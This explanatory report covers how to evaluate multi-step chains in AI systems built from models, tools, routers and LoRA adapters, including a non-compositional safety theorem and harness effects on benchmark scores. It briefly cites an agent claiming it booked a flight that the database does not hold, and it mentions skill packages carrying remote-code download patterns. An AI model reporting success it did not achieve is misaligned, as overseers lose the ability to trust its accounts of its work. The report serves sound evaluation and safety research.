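# Evaluating path-dependent skill chains in AI systems that combine tools, routers and adapters

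## What tools, routers and adapters do, and what path dependence means

A compound AI system combines one or more language models with tools (programs that a model can call), routers (logic that picks which model handles a piece of work) and adapters (small sets of added weights that specialise a model for one kind of job). Some of the system's abilities and harms appear only when its parts act in a certain sequence, so testing each part separately can miss them. Evaluating path-dependent skill chains means testing the sequences themselves. The practice has no settled name or standard method. The evidence comes from separate literatures on compound systems, routing, adapters and agent skills, and much of it is in recent preprints that each report one set of experiments.

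Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, trace the term "compound AI system" to a post from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab. They define such a system as f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models, C the set of other components and D the design that connects them. Path dependence comes mostly from D. Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026), in *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, describe that design as control logic that determines what component processes an input, what context the component receives and how intermediate results combine. Two systems with identical models and tools can therefore behave differently if their designs differ.

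Chen and colleagues count a fine-tuned model as a compound system only if it also has external components, because fine-tuning refines the model itself. This distinction is awkward for testing because software can now switch added weights on and off during a job. From here on, a component is any part that someone can swap or remove: a model, a tool, a router, an adapter or a package of instructions.

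### One task, step by step

Suppose a file called company.yaml has one line giving revenue as 4100, followed by the comment "thousands of euros", and another giving the number of employees as 50. A user asks the system to find the revenue figure, convert the file to JSON, and write a program that computes revenue per employee in euros.

The system has two tools. One searches files and returns the matching lines; the other is a workspace that saves files and runs programs. A router can choose a small model, the same small model with an adapter for file conversion switched on, or a large model. A run might go like this:

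1. The router receives the instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request, and selects the small model. The small model receives the same text and emits a structured call to the search tool. The tool returns the two lines, comment included.
2. The router now receives everything from before plus the call and the two lines. It selects the small model with the adapter on, which emits a short conversion script. The workspace runs the script, puts company.json in place of company.yaml, and returns the word "done".
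3. The router selects the large model. Because the comment is still in view, the large model writes a program that multiplies the revenue by 1,000 before it divides by 50. The workspace runs the program and returns 82,000.
4. The router keeps the large model, which reports the figure to the user.

A tool is a program or service that the model can call and whose output returns to the model. The harness is the software that carries these messages. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model on its own takes text in, puts text out and keeps no memory between calls; its request to use a tool has no effect until a harness executes it. The glossary defines the harness as the loop that executes calls, and the "scaffold" as the instructions and tool descriptions. It also acknowledges that products such as Claude Code use "harness" for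 everything outside the model, and that many of these terms lack accepted definitions. This report uses the broad sense because it is more useful here. The harness passes messages, runs tools, manages what stays in the model's context and sets limits.

The harness is easy to overlook when something goes wrong. If it stripped comments from tool outputs to save space, the program in step 3 would print 82, and the mistake would look like the large model's. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* accordingly treats any evaluation of an agent as an evaluation of harness and model together. (An "evaluation harness" is a different piece of software, the one that runs the tests and grades them.)

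### Routers that decide once and routers that decide at every step

A router decides which model, adapter or tool handles a request or a single step. In the simplest pattern that Gravara and colleagues describe, the router estimates the difficulty or subject of a request and picks one model before any work starts. They contrast this with a cascade, which starts with a cheap model and moves to stronger ones until a scoring function accepts the output. If the router chose only once per request, one model would handle the whole example, so either the large model would perform a trivial file search or the small one would write the program.

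A step-level router chooses again before each model call. *TwinRouterBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a rule that takes everything visible before the next call and returns a tier of cost and capability. A request-level router can work similarly if it is given the whole conversation as a single query. But Yang and colleagues point out that developers train and score request-level routers on one-shot prompts. Those scores don't show whether choosing a cheap tier at one step makes a later step fail.

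Some designs give the router more than the conversation. *Agentic Routing* (2026), a report by TokenRhythm Technologies, bases each choice on the full state of the harness, including the history of tool use, the results of checks and whether the system is recovering from a failure. The router and the model it selects may therefore have different information at the same step.

Whatever the router receives, its choices affect its later inputs. The small model's search call in step 1 is part of what the router receives in step 2, and a different model might have searched for something else. Yang and colleagues note that with n models and m steps, checking every route takes nᵐ runs. Even the small example, with three options at each of four model calls, has 81 routes.

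### Adapters, merged or switched

An adapter is a small set of added weights that specialises a base model. Most are LoRAs, short for low-rank adaptation, a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. A language model consists largely of matrices of weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in a matrix; LoRA freezes the original matrix W₀ and learns a correction:

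W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. For an input x, the layer outputs W₀x + BAx. Hu and colleagues also scale BAx by a constant. A square matrix of width 12,288, the size they cite for GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while A and B at rank 4 together hold about 98,000. Using that rank and adapting only two kinds of matrix reduced the file stored for each specialised version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

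"Merging" has more than one meaning in this literature. With a single adapter, it means computing W₀ + BA once and storing the result, so the adapter adds no delay when the model runs. One can undo this by subtracting BA, and then add another adapter's B′A′. With several adapters, merging means combining them into one permanent correction, which in the simplest case gives the weights W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Every input then passes through both corrections, whether or not the job needs both. Compared with using the first adapter alone, the layer's output for an input x shifts by exactly B₂A₂x. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) distinguishes a further variant, which keeps the adapters' weights separate and adds their outputs, so the mix can change from one input to the next.

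Switching keeps the adapters separate and activates one at a time. In the example, the conversion adapter is active only in step 2. If the designers had merged it into the small model, it would also have been active during the search in step 1.

*WeAct* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the model two extra tools, one that loads an adapter and one that releases it. The model chooses when to call them in one version of the system, while the other version uses a workflow that prescribes an order of planning, searching and writing. *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)* (Ge, 2026) tests a similar switch on a task much like the one above, in which the model converts a file and then writes a program that uses the data. In both systems, a single event is a tool call, a routing choice and a change of adapter, so a log that records it as only one of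 these will mislead readers.

Each adapter passes mainly text to the next. After each switch, Shi and colleagues rebuild the model's cache (its stored intermediate results for the text so far) from the conversation using the new weights, so the incoming adapter receives the previous adapter's text but none of its internal computation. Ge notes that methods for reusing the cache across adapters already exist, and a system that used them would carry over cached results as well as text.

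### Two meanings of "skill"

Researchers use "skill" to mean an ability, as Ge does when asking whether skills learned in separate training runs compose. The word gained a second meaning in October 2025, when Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* introduced skills as folders of instructions, scripts and resources that an agent finds and loads when it needs them. Anthropic published the format as an open standard that December. According to the standard's documentation, Agent Skills' *What are skills*, an agent starts with only the name and description of each skill and reads more of the folder when a task matches.

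*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such a folder from a tool. A tool offers one operation, such as running a search. The folder holds know-how about when to search, what order to do things in, what to try if the search fails, and how to judge that the job is complete.

From here on, "skill" means an ability that can be tested on its own, such as converting YAML to JSON, and "skill package" means the folder. A model may convert files well without a package, and adding a package may not improve its results.

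A chain is a sequence of steps in which at least one later step uses the output of an earlier one. For example, a system that searches, converts what it finds and then writes a program is running a chain of three skills. A path is the full sequence of calls, routing choices and adapter states in one run. One chain can have a great many paths.

### The prefix, and dependence on the path

Everything that the model or router can see before a given step is its prefix. Yang and colleagues give the rule by which it grows, and Shi and colleagues use the same one:

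hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ∥ [aₜ, oₜ]

Here hₜ is the history before step t, aₜ is the model's message, oₜ is the tool's output, and the double bar means "followed by". Shi and colleagues add a variable zₜ for the active adapter, so the next message depends on both the history and the weights in use when the model produces it.

Real harnesses do not always keep the whole history. Shi and colleagues' harness keeps the original task and the five latest user and tool messages in full, but replaces the contents of older tool outputs with placeholders. In a longer job, such a harness would eventually remove the comment about thousands of euros from the context, and a program written after that would contain an error that an earlier one would have avoided.

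Path dependence means that the chance of success or harm at a step depends on which steps came before and what they left behind. Nearly every multi-step system has it in a weak sense, since each message responds to the last. The claim becomes worth testing when it specifies that a component's success rate on the same job changes when the earlier steps change. For example, the large model in step 3 prints 82,000 after one set of earlier steps and 82 after another.

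Earlier steps can affect later ones through their outputs. If the search tool returns the number without the comment that gives its unit, the large model cannot determine the unit. The files on disk are the same as in a run where the tool returns the comment, and only the text in the prefix differs.

Path dependence can also act through the environment, which the update rule leaves out. Suppose the conversion script fails silently, the workspace still returns "done", and last year's company.json is in the folder. The program then runs on the old data without an error. The prefix before step 3 is word for word the same as in the good run. Anthropic's guide distinguishes a transcript, the full record of a run, from an outcome, the final state of the environment. In its example, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. Anyone who saves only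 transcripts cannot detect this kind of dependence.

The order of the steps can matter even when the steps stay the same. JSON has no syntax for comments, so the conversion drops the note about thousands of euros. If the search comes before the conversion, the unit is already in the prefix when the file changes, but if it comes after, the search finds a number with no unit. Here the order changes what is in the file at the time of the search, and so changes the text the search returns. Order could also matter when the file and the text stay the same, because the same messages in a different sequence make a different prefix, and the model may respond to it differently. A fair test of order needs the same steps in both runs, since otherwise a missing step could explain the result.

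### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The weakest claim one can make about a compound system is that its parts work together. The example supports this claim by returning 82,000, which is end-to-end success, meaning that the whole task was completed, judged by its final outcome. This result doesn't show whether the adapter or the router contributed anything, because the large model might have succeeded with just the two tools.

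A stronger claim is that the whole does something no part does by itself. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that compound systems improve on the base model's performance and can also let it perform entirely new tasks. Distinguishing a new ability from an improvement requires running the parts in isolation. Almost any pairing of a model with a workspace can meet the stronger claim, because a model without tools cannot save a file and a workspace without a model cannot write programs. In Ge's more demanding version, switching between adapters solved a few tasks that no single adapter solved when left on throughout.

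Neither claim implies that the result depends on the path. A model with a calculator can do sums it can't do alone, but it may not matter when in the task it uses the calculator. The path can also matter when parts add no new ability. The large model and the two tools may be able to do the whole job without the router or adapter, but converting the file before searching it still turns 82,000 into 82.

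## Why testing each part alone does not settle what the system can do

Even a few components can form too many sequences to test them all. One shortcut is to test each component once and use the results to predict how a chain will perform. The simplest method multiplies the success rates. If a chain has ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the predicted success rate for the whole chain is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

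### What the multiplication assumes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, make two assumptions when they derive this rule. The chance of success at a step is the same whatever happened earlier, and the system never corrects a mistake. Success over t steps is then pᵗ, where p is the success rate of one step. The longest chain that the system completes with probability s is roughly

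H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s at one half, a system that gets 95% of steps right can complete about 14 steps, and one that gets 99% right can complete about 69. The rule is just as sensitive to errors in measuring p. If a part scores 95% on its own but 90% inside the chain, the predicted success rate over ten steps should have been 0.35 instead of 0.60.

A version of the rule that needs no assumptions is

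P(all succeed) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁)

P(S₂ | S₁) is the success rate of step 2 in runs where step 1 succeeded. Testing a part alone instead measures its success rate on inputs the tester chose. Multiplying these isolated rates reliably estimates the whole chain's success rate only if they match the conditional rates.

A chain's success rate can differ from the product of its steps' average success rates even when no step influences another. Suppose each step in a ten-step chain always succeeds on the easier half of the tasks and succeeds 90% of the time on the harder half. Each step then averages 95%, and the product for ten steps is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. But the chain's average success rate is (1 + 0.35) / 2, or about 0.67. So a chain can do better than the product without later steps correcting earlier errors.

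### Errors that make later errors more likely

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption that a model's success rate stays constant from step to step, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave the model a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant success rate would have to be about 95.5% or lower per step to produce that many failures.

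The growing length of the conversation and the mistakes it contained both seemed possible explanations. To separate them, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had updated its previous total properly, even if that total was wrong.

Both explanations were partly right. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning. It also occurred in larger models. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose.

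The models that escaped were Qwen3 models with "thinking" enabled, which reason before each answer. Their accuracy stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue the pattern they see, or that leaving the reasoning from earlier turns out of the history may help. Showing ordinary models only the most recent turns also helped, although this works because a running total depends on nothing older than the last answer. Asking models to recheck their previous total gave mixed results.

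Self-conditioning makes a second mistake more likely while the first is still in the prefix. It doesn't change the chance of a flawless run, which the product rule estimates and which only the effect of length reduces. If a single mistake fails the whole job, self-conditioning therefore can't lower the score, but it matters in jobs that tolerate or repair some mistakes. Much work with tools is like this, since an agent can often rerun a search or rewrite a file.

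The evidence from such work is less clear. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that roughly 20% in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, but they acknowledge that judging individual steps in these tasks is subjective. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, used a larger set of runs from the Toolathlon benchmark, where 22 models each attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times. Lee treats a tool as standard for a task if more than half of the successful runs used it. A call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to use a non-standard tool if the previous call had also used one. Lee calls this drift causal, which seems too strong, because a run that adopts an unusual plan will use several unusual tools in a row without any one call causing the next.

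A small experiment gives firmer evidence that a mistake can persist, which is different from causing new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, process a ledger of 400 records and number each one. Without intervention, the model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's history by 10, and in all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number. When a reminder of the true count preceded each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

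In the same experiment, inserting a block of irrelevant text before each record made the numbering fail in 20 of 20 runs, while the model's arithmetic on each record showed no clear change. A test of numbering alone, without that text, would have given the model a perfect score. Tool outputs often contain text irrelevant to the next step, so a chain could easily create the condition that the isolated test left out. However, Serval used one small model, and larger ones may do better.

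### Feedback that repairs earlier errors

A chain can also succeed more often than the product rule predicts. Suppose each of the ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, a tool reports every failure, and one retry fixes half of them. Each step's success rate then rises to 97.5%, and the chain's rises from about 60% to about 78%.

*Harness-Bench* (2026), which compares agent harnesses on the same tasks, describes a DeepSeek model that called a text-reading tool its harness did not have. The model received a list of the available tools and then read the file through the command line. A test that graded only the first call would have recorded a failure.

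Tools can fail without reporting an error. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested a detector that adds a warning to the tool's result when it finds such a failure. Across four models, the warnings raised the number of successful workflows from 35 to 90 out of 320 (10.9% to 28.1%). Both groups had instructions to inspect unexpected outputs, so that general advice alone was not enough. After a warning, the agent switched to a suggested substitute about half of the time. Most workflows still failed, so a chain can still perform poorly even when its error messages are good.

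One reason is that agents often fail to act on evidence available to them. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents use such evidence well.

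Partial repairs may not help much. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents finished more tasks when they recovered completely from an error, but partial recovery did little better than none. Agents that recovered from one error were also better at recovering from later errors of the same type, with only limited evidence of a benefit for other types. Recovery also varies with the type of model. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that thinking models recovered from detected failures at two to three times the rate of ordinary instruction-following models on benchmarks that reward step-by-step computation. The ordinary models recovered more often on LogiQA2, which the paper classes as pattern matching.

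An evaluation can also fail to detect when a model recovers from an error. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, tested five open-weight models on tasks of one to eight steps, once with a correct history at every step and once with the model's own history. They required each call to match one fixed reference sequence exactly. Once a model left that sequence, the expected values depended on tool constants that the model never saw. The models returned to the sequence at 0 of 580 steps. Noorain and colleagues point out that the scoring rule guaranteed this result, so it does not show whether the models could recover.

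Feedback helps only if it matches the environment. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, separated the two experimentally. They stopped an agent just after it had written to a database, then restored the database to its state either before or after the write. Independently, they set the tool's receipt to report success or failure. A model then took over and tried to finish the task. With gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5 taking over, the success rates across 65 families of task were:

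| State of the database | Receipt reports success | Receipt reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The write took effect | 49% | 38% |
| The write did not take effect | 28% | 45% |

The bottom left cell is the earlier example, in which a conversion fails and the workspace still returns "done". The same model with the same receipt did about 20 points better when the receipt was true. A score for the model alone can't show this difference. The pattern was statistically clear in six of the eight models that Pakhomov and colleagues tested. However, the two receipts differ in content as well as truth, since only the failure receipt states that no data changed.

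Their second experiment limits what one can conclude from the running totals. After an agent had stored a wrong value, a truthful note about the error raised the share of remaining items that the next model got right from 51% to 66%. Rewriting the history so that the agent appeared to have stored the correct value lowered it from 50% to 44%. Cleaning the history works in Sinha and colleagues' task because the conversation is the only place where the total exists. A database keeps the error after someone edits the conversation. (The note also came from the user, while the rewritten value appeared as the agent's own action, so truth may not be the only cause of the difference.)

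### Spera's theorem about combined capabilities

Isolated tests can lead to wrong conclusions about both success rates and which outcomes are possible at all. Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their combination is not.

The proof uses rules of the form (S, T), where a system that has every capability in S also gains those in T. The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is the smallest set that contains A and that no rule can extend. One can compute it by starting with A and repeatedly adding the results of every rule whose prerequisites are all present, until nothing new appears. Spera calls A safe if cl(A) contains no forbidden capability.

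Now take three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, with f forbidden, and a single rule: u₁ and u₂ together give f. For example, u₁ could be reading customer records, u₂ sending email outside the company, and f sending customer records outside the company. The closures are

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

Each of the first two sets is safe, and their union is not.

A graph of pairwise links cannot express this, because a link from u to v means that u alone is enough to obtain v. If f is reachable from u₁ and u₂ together, some path of links leads to f from either u₁ or u₂. That starting node can then reach f without the other, which contradicts one of the first two closures. Spera acknowledges that one can add an artificial node meaning "has both", but reaching that node requires the same joint rule that the ordinary links lack.

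A graph of pairwise links differs from a test of every pair, which would reveal f by running u₁ and u₂ together. But even that test could miss a rule with three prerequisites.

Spera also tried to measure how common joint prerequisites are, using 900 recorded runs or task plans from two public benchmarks. At least one joint prerequisite appeared in 47.4% of those from ToolBench and 36.5% of those from TaskBench, or 42.6% overall. TaskBench supplies graphs showing which tools depend on which. For ToolBench, a program inferred the dependencies by looking for capabilities that no single earlier one could explain. Two people labelled a tenth of the sample by hand and mostly agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81).

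The 42.6% figure may be inaccurate. Agreement between two people doesn't establish how accurate the program is, and Spera concedes that the program may systematically count too many or too few. The same team processed both datasets, and results for two further benchmarks are still pending. Most importantly, a joint prerequisite need not be dangerous. In Spera's example of booking a trip, the system needs a user profile, a flight search and a hotel search before it can find the best price. The figure suggests that joint rules are common in benchmarks of multi-tool work, but it doesn't show how common harmful ones are.

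The theorem is sound, and its three-line proof is easy to check. Spera describes the counterexample as deliberately minimal and accepts that the logic is old, since specialists in logic programming have long known that joint conditions behave this way and security researchers have studied how permissions combine for decades. The contribution is to apply this logic to AI agents. Spera works at a company, Minerva CQ, and declares a provisional patent on the methods. That is a reason to want independent replication of the measurements and of the claims that the method is useful, though not a reason to doubt the proof.

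Another theorem in the paper is wrong. Spera claims that adding capabilities brings diminishing returns (submodularity) and uses this to guarantee the quality of a simple search procedure. The three-capability example refutes the claim. Starting from nothing, u₁ and u₂ each produce a closure of size 1, but together they produce a closure of size 3, and diminishing returns would allow at most 2. The search guarantee depends on this claim, though the main theorem doesn't.

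The main theorem shows that a system isn't necessarily safe just because each of its parts is safe. Knowledge of the parts can still be useful, since someone who already knows all the joint rules can quickly compute the closure of any combination without running the system. But isolated tests don't reveal those rules. The same could be true of skill packages that are harmless alone.

Closure also leaves out most of path dependence. It treats the starting capabilities as a set, so it is the same whether the system searches before converting or converts before searching, even though one order gives 82,000 and the other gives 82. Closure also only adds capabilities, whereas in a real chain a conversion can delete a comment that a later step needs, or a merged adapter can fail at a task that a separate one handled. Spera's theorem supports testing components together, but testing them in different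 orders needs a separate argument.

### The same model in two harnesses

The software around a model can change its score by more than the difference between good and mediocre models. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

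"Adapter" here means harness software that connects to features of OpenAI's own service, not the added weights that the word means elsewhere. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so it doesn't rely on those notes alone.

The two headline scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, maximum for 62.7% and "high" for 99.9%. A large gap remains when the settings match, with scores of 62.7% and 98.6% at maximum effort and 17.5% and 98.0% at low effort. With reasoning effort set to none, the Provider Adapter still gave 96.7%. The 99.9% score cost about $19,000 to produce, and the 62.7% score about $26,000.

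OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was reporting on its own product, but ARC Prize's later figures for Astra are consistent with this result.

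Comparing scores across harnesses can be misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness, so the difference reflects both a better model and better software.

Path dependence is a plausible explanation for the gap between harnesses, since they differ mainly in what they keep from earlier steps. The gap alone does not show it, because each score is an average over whole games and the harnesses also differ in other ways. Nobody ran the experiment needed to confirm it, which would give Astra two different histories leading to the same game position and compare what happens next.

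### When a test of one part is enough

Single-part tests are still useful. Fewer are needed, since three models and two tools require five sets of tests, while the small example at the start has 81 possible routes. They are also easier to repeat, because the tester controls the input. When a score changes between two versions of a model and the prompts and tools are the same, the model is the most likely cause. ARC Prize defends its Standard harness on similar grounds, arguing that a minimal interface shared by every provider allows a fair comparison of models, even if it understates what each can do in its developer's own product.

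Single-part tests can also set an upper limit on a chain's success rate, because a chain can't succeed more often than a step it requires. If a model can't do that step on any input the chain might supply, the chain will fail unless there is another way to do the step. Such alternatives are easy to miss. In one *Harness-Bench* task, a Qwen model got errors from an image reader and worked around them through the command line.

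Lower limits on what a system can do are often more useful for safety than upper limits. If a model gives dangerous instructions without tools, a system that passes it the same request and returns its answer can give them too. A filter or router might prevent that, but the model would still have the ability. A model's failure when tested alone doesn't show that the system will fail, because the model may succeed with a tool or on a second attempt after an error message.

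Testing each step alone is enough to assess a whole chain under fairly strict conditions. Each step should start from a fresh context and receive an input that software has already checked, and no step should leave behind files or settings that affect another. In the revenue example, the program-writing step could receive only a verified record containing the figure, its unit and the number of employees, so how the search had gone would make no difference. The tester would still need test inputs that resemble the records the chain produces, and would have to check that the steps' combined permissions don't allow any new actions.

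If it is unclear whether these conditions hold, evaluators can run a few dozen complete chains and compare the result with the product rule. A large gap means the isolated scores are not a safe basis for a decision. A close match is weaker evidence, because two departures from the rule can cancel out. Suppose the steps succeed 95% of the time in isolation but only 90% inside the chain, and error messages let the agent repair half of the failures. Each step then succeeds 95% of the time again, and a ten-step chain succeeds 60% of the time, as the product rule predicts. If someone replaces a tool with one that returns no error messages, the chain's success rate drops to 35%, even if the new tool's score in isolation is the same.

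## Listing the possible chains and choosing which to test

Before evaluators can run even a few dozen complete chains, they need to know which chains the system can form. They can work this out in four steps:

1. List every component and its version.
2. Record what each component reads, what it returns and what it may change.
3. Draw a link wherever one component's output can affect another's input, or the chance that the system selects it.
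4. Mark the outcomes that matter, such as a wrong figure in an answer or a deleted file.

The chains worth considering are the routes through these links that end at a marked outcome.

### Making the inventory

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines an agent as its prompt, its tools, its model (including the version and sampling settings) and the logic that controls its steps. An inventory of a compound system also needs to list the router and its thresholds, each adapter and whether it is merged, each skill package, and the harness settings that determine what stays in context. Providers can update hosted models without notice, so the inventory should include the date as well as the model's name.

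Song, Pu and Zhao (2026), in *SkillOps*, offer a useful template. They describe each skill in a library by its preconditions, its operation, the output it produces, a check on that output, and its known ways of failing. If the check is missing, they call this a validation gap, and it deserves a mark in the inventory because a bad output can pass to the next step unnoticed. The template has no separate entry for side effects, so testers should add one. For the revenue example, the inventory might look like this:

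| Component | Reads | Returns | May change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search tool | Files in the folder | Matching lines | Nothing |
| Workspace | Scripts and files | Program output, or "done" | Files in the folder |
| Small and large models | The prefix | A tool call or an answer | Nothing directly |
| Conversion adapter | The prefix, as part of the small model | A conversion script | Nothing directly |
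| Router | The prefix | A model and an adapter setting | Nothing directly |
| Harness | All messages and tool outputs | The next prefix | What stays in context |

### Why interfaces don't reveal all the links

Some links are easy to see. The lines the search tool returns enter the prefix, so they can affect both the router's next choice and the program the large model writes.

The link from the workspace to the search tool is harder to spot, and someone who compared only the two tools' inputs and outputs would miss it. The search tool never receives the workspace's output, but it reads the file after the conversion has removed its comment.

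Matching skills by their interfaces can also suggest links that don't matter. Song and colleagues separately record whether one skill's output has the right type for the next skill and whether it supplies something the next skill needs. Most components in a language-model system exchange text, so nearly all of them have compatible types. A tester can't tell from this whether the text includes what the next skill needs, such as the unit.

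Links depend on the task too. If the user asks only for the number of employees, the tools are the same but the order of searching and converting no longer matters, because the answer is 50 with or without the comment. One inventory can therefore serve the whole system, but each kind of task needs its own graph of links. Testers can check a suspected link by changing the earlier component's output and seeing whether anything later in the chain changes.

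In *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate two kinds of dependency in their benchmark for robots that use software tools. In a data dependency, a tool's input comes from an earlier tool's output. In a state dependency, a tool needs the environment to be in a condition that an earlier tool created. Their example of a state dependency is a grasp planner that needs an object detector to have located the target, though this could equally be a data dependency if the detector passes the location on. A clearer example comes from the rules of one of their simulated homes, where the robot must open a closed container before it can pick up an object inside, even though opening the container passes no data to the next action.

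A transcript is often enough to trace a data dependency, but to trace a state dependency, testers need to record the environment before and after each step.

The benchmark also gives some idea of whether a language model could draft the graph. Zhou and colleagues tested eight models on 100 items drawing on 112 candidate tools, asking for the smallest set of tools that would do each job, in a workable order. About a fifth of the items had a valid but counterintuitive order, so that models couldn't rely on familiar sequences. The models found exactly the right set in 36% to 71% of items but satisfied 85% to 98% of the ordering requirements. Most of the stronger models rarely left out a necessary tool but often added unnecessary ones.

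Extra links are tolerable in a first draft, since a tester can delete a superfluous link more easily than notice a missing one. But each benchmark item had one goal and one correct set of tools, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether models can find the chains that nobody intended, which evaluators also need.

### Dependencies hidden in skill packages

A skill package can depend on other packages, ordinary software libraries and outside services. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,434,046 public skill packages downloaded from GitHub. Only 1.40% had a field that could declare dependencies, but 36.60% had at least one dependency. The other evidence of dependencies was in the packages' instructions and scripts.

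A skill package's full dependency graph can be much larger than its own list of dependencies. One package, windows-95-web-designer, lists three other skill packages and no software libraries. Following those three packages and their dependencies leads to 1,938 components, 1,754 of them software libraries. This is an extreme case, and most packages have few dependencies beyond those they list. Still, 22.42% of the packages with dependencies use software libraries only through other skill packages.

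Jia and colleagues also searched for six families of text patterns associated with security risks, such as commands that download and run remote code. In each family, between 60% and 78% of the affected packages had the pattern only in a dependency, so a reviewer who read just the top package would have missed it. These matches are reasons to look closer, not confirmed vulnerabilities. The share was much smaller for packages that public reports had already named as malicious, with 26 of the 194 affected packages inheriting the problem solely through a dependency.

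Names are a poor way to identify packages in an inventory, because 58.73% of the packages shared a name with at least one other and the contents usually differed. A repository path and a hash (a short code computed from the file's contents) are safer.

Dependencies can also form loops, in which packages refer back to each other. Among packages with dependencies, 30.41% led to at least one package in a loop, and one suite has 140 packages that refer to one another. Jia and colleagues' program lists the components by visiting each package once, but the number of possible paths through a loop is unlimited unless the tester sets a maximum number of steps.

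On 500 packages that two researchers had labelled by hand, the extraction program found 98% of the dependencies, and 92% of those it reported were real. DeepSeek-v4-pro, with a single fixed prompt, found 55%, and only 48% of those it reported were real, so asking a language model to read the packages may not be enough. Even a perfect extraction would list only the dependencies that appear in the files, but an agent can combine two unrelated packages when a task needs both.

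### How many paths there are

Suppose a system has 12 tools, 4 tiers of model and 3 adapter settings (off, first adapter, second adapter). If each step uses one of each, there are 12 × 4 × 3 = 144 options per step. Three steps then give

144³ = 2,985,984 paths.

Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent run on a frontier model costs $5 to $15. At $5 per run, running each path once would cost about $15 million. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 trials cost about 3 cents each, and at that price running each path once would still cost about $89,000.

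Some of these paths may be impossible. If both adapters fit only the cheapest model, there are 6 valid pairings of model and adapter instead of 12. Each step then has 72 options, and three steps have 373,248 paths, which is still too many to test.

### Covering every pair of settings

Software testers face the same problem with programs that have many settings. A covering array is a set of tests that includes every combination of values for any t settings. With t = 2, it includes every pair of values for any two settings.

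Take three settings with two values each: tool A or B, small or large model, adapter on or off. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

- A, small, off
- A, large, on
- B, small, on
- B, large, off

The three-step system has nine settings, since each step has a tool, a model tier and an adapter setting. The tools at steps 1 and 2 alone form 12 × 12 = 144 pairs, and each test covers only one of them. Covering every pair takes at least 144 tests, or one for every 20,736 paths.

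The array of 144 tests will probably miss a failure that needs three particular tools in a particular order. Each test includes one sequence of three tools, and there are 12³ = 1,728 such sequences, so the array includes at most a twelfth of them. Covering every combination of three settings would take at least 1,728 tests, and covering every pair of complete steps, with tool, tier and adapter specified in both, would take at least 20,736.

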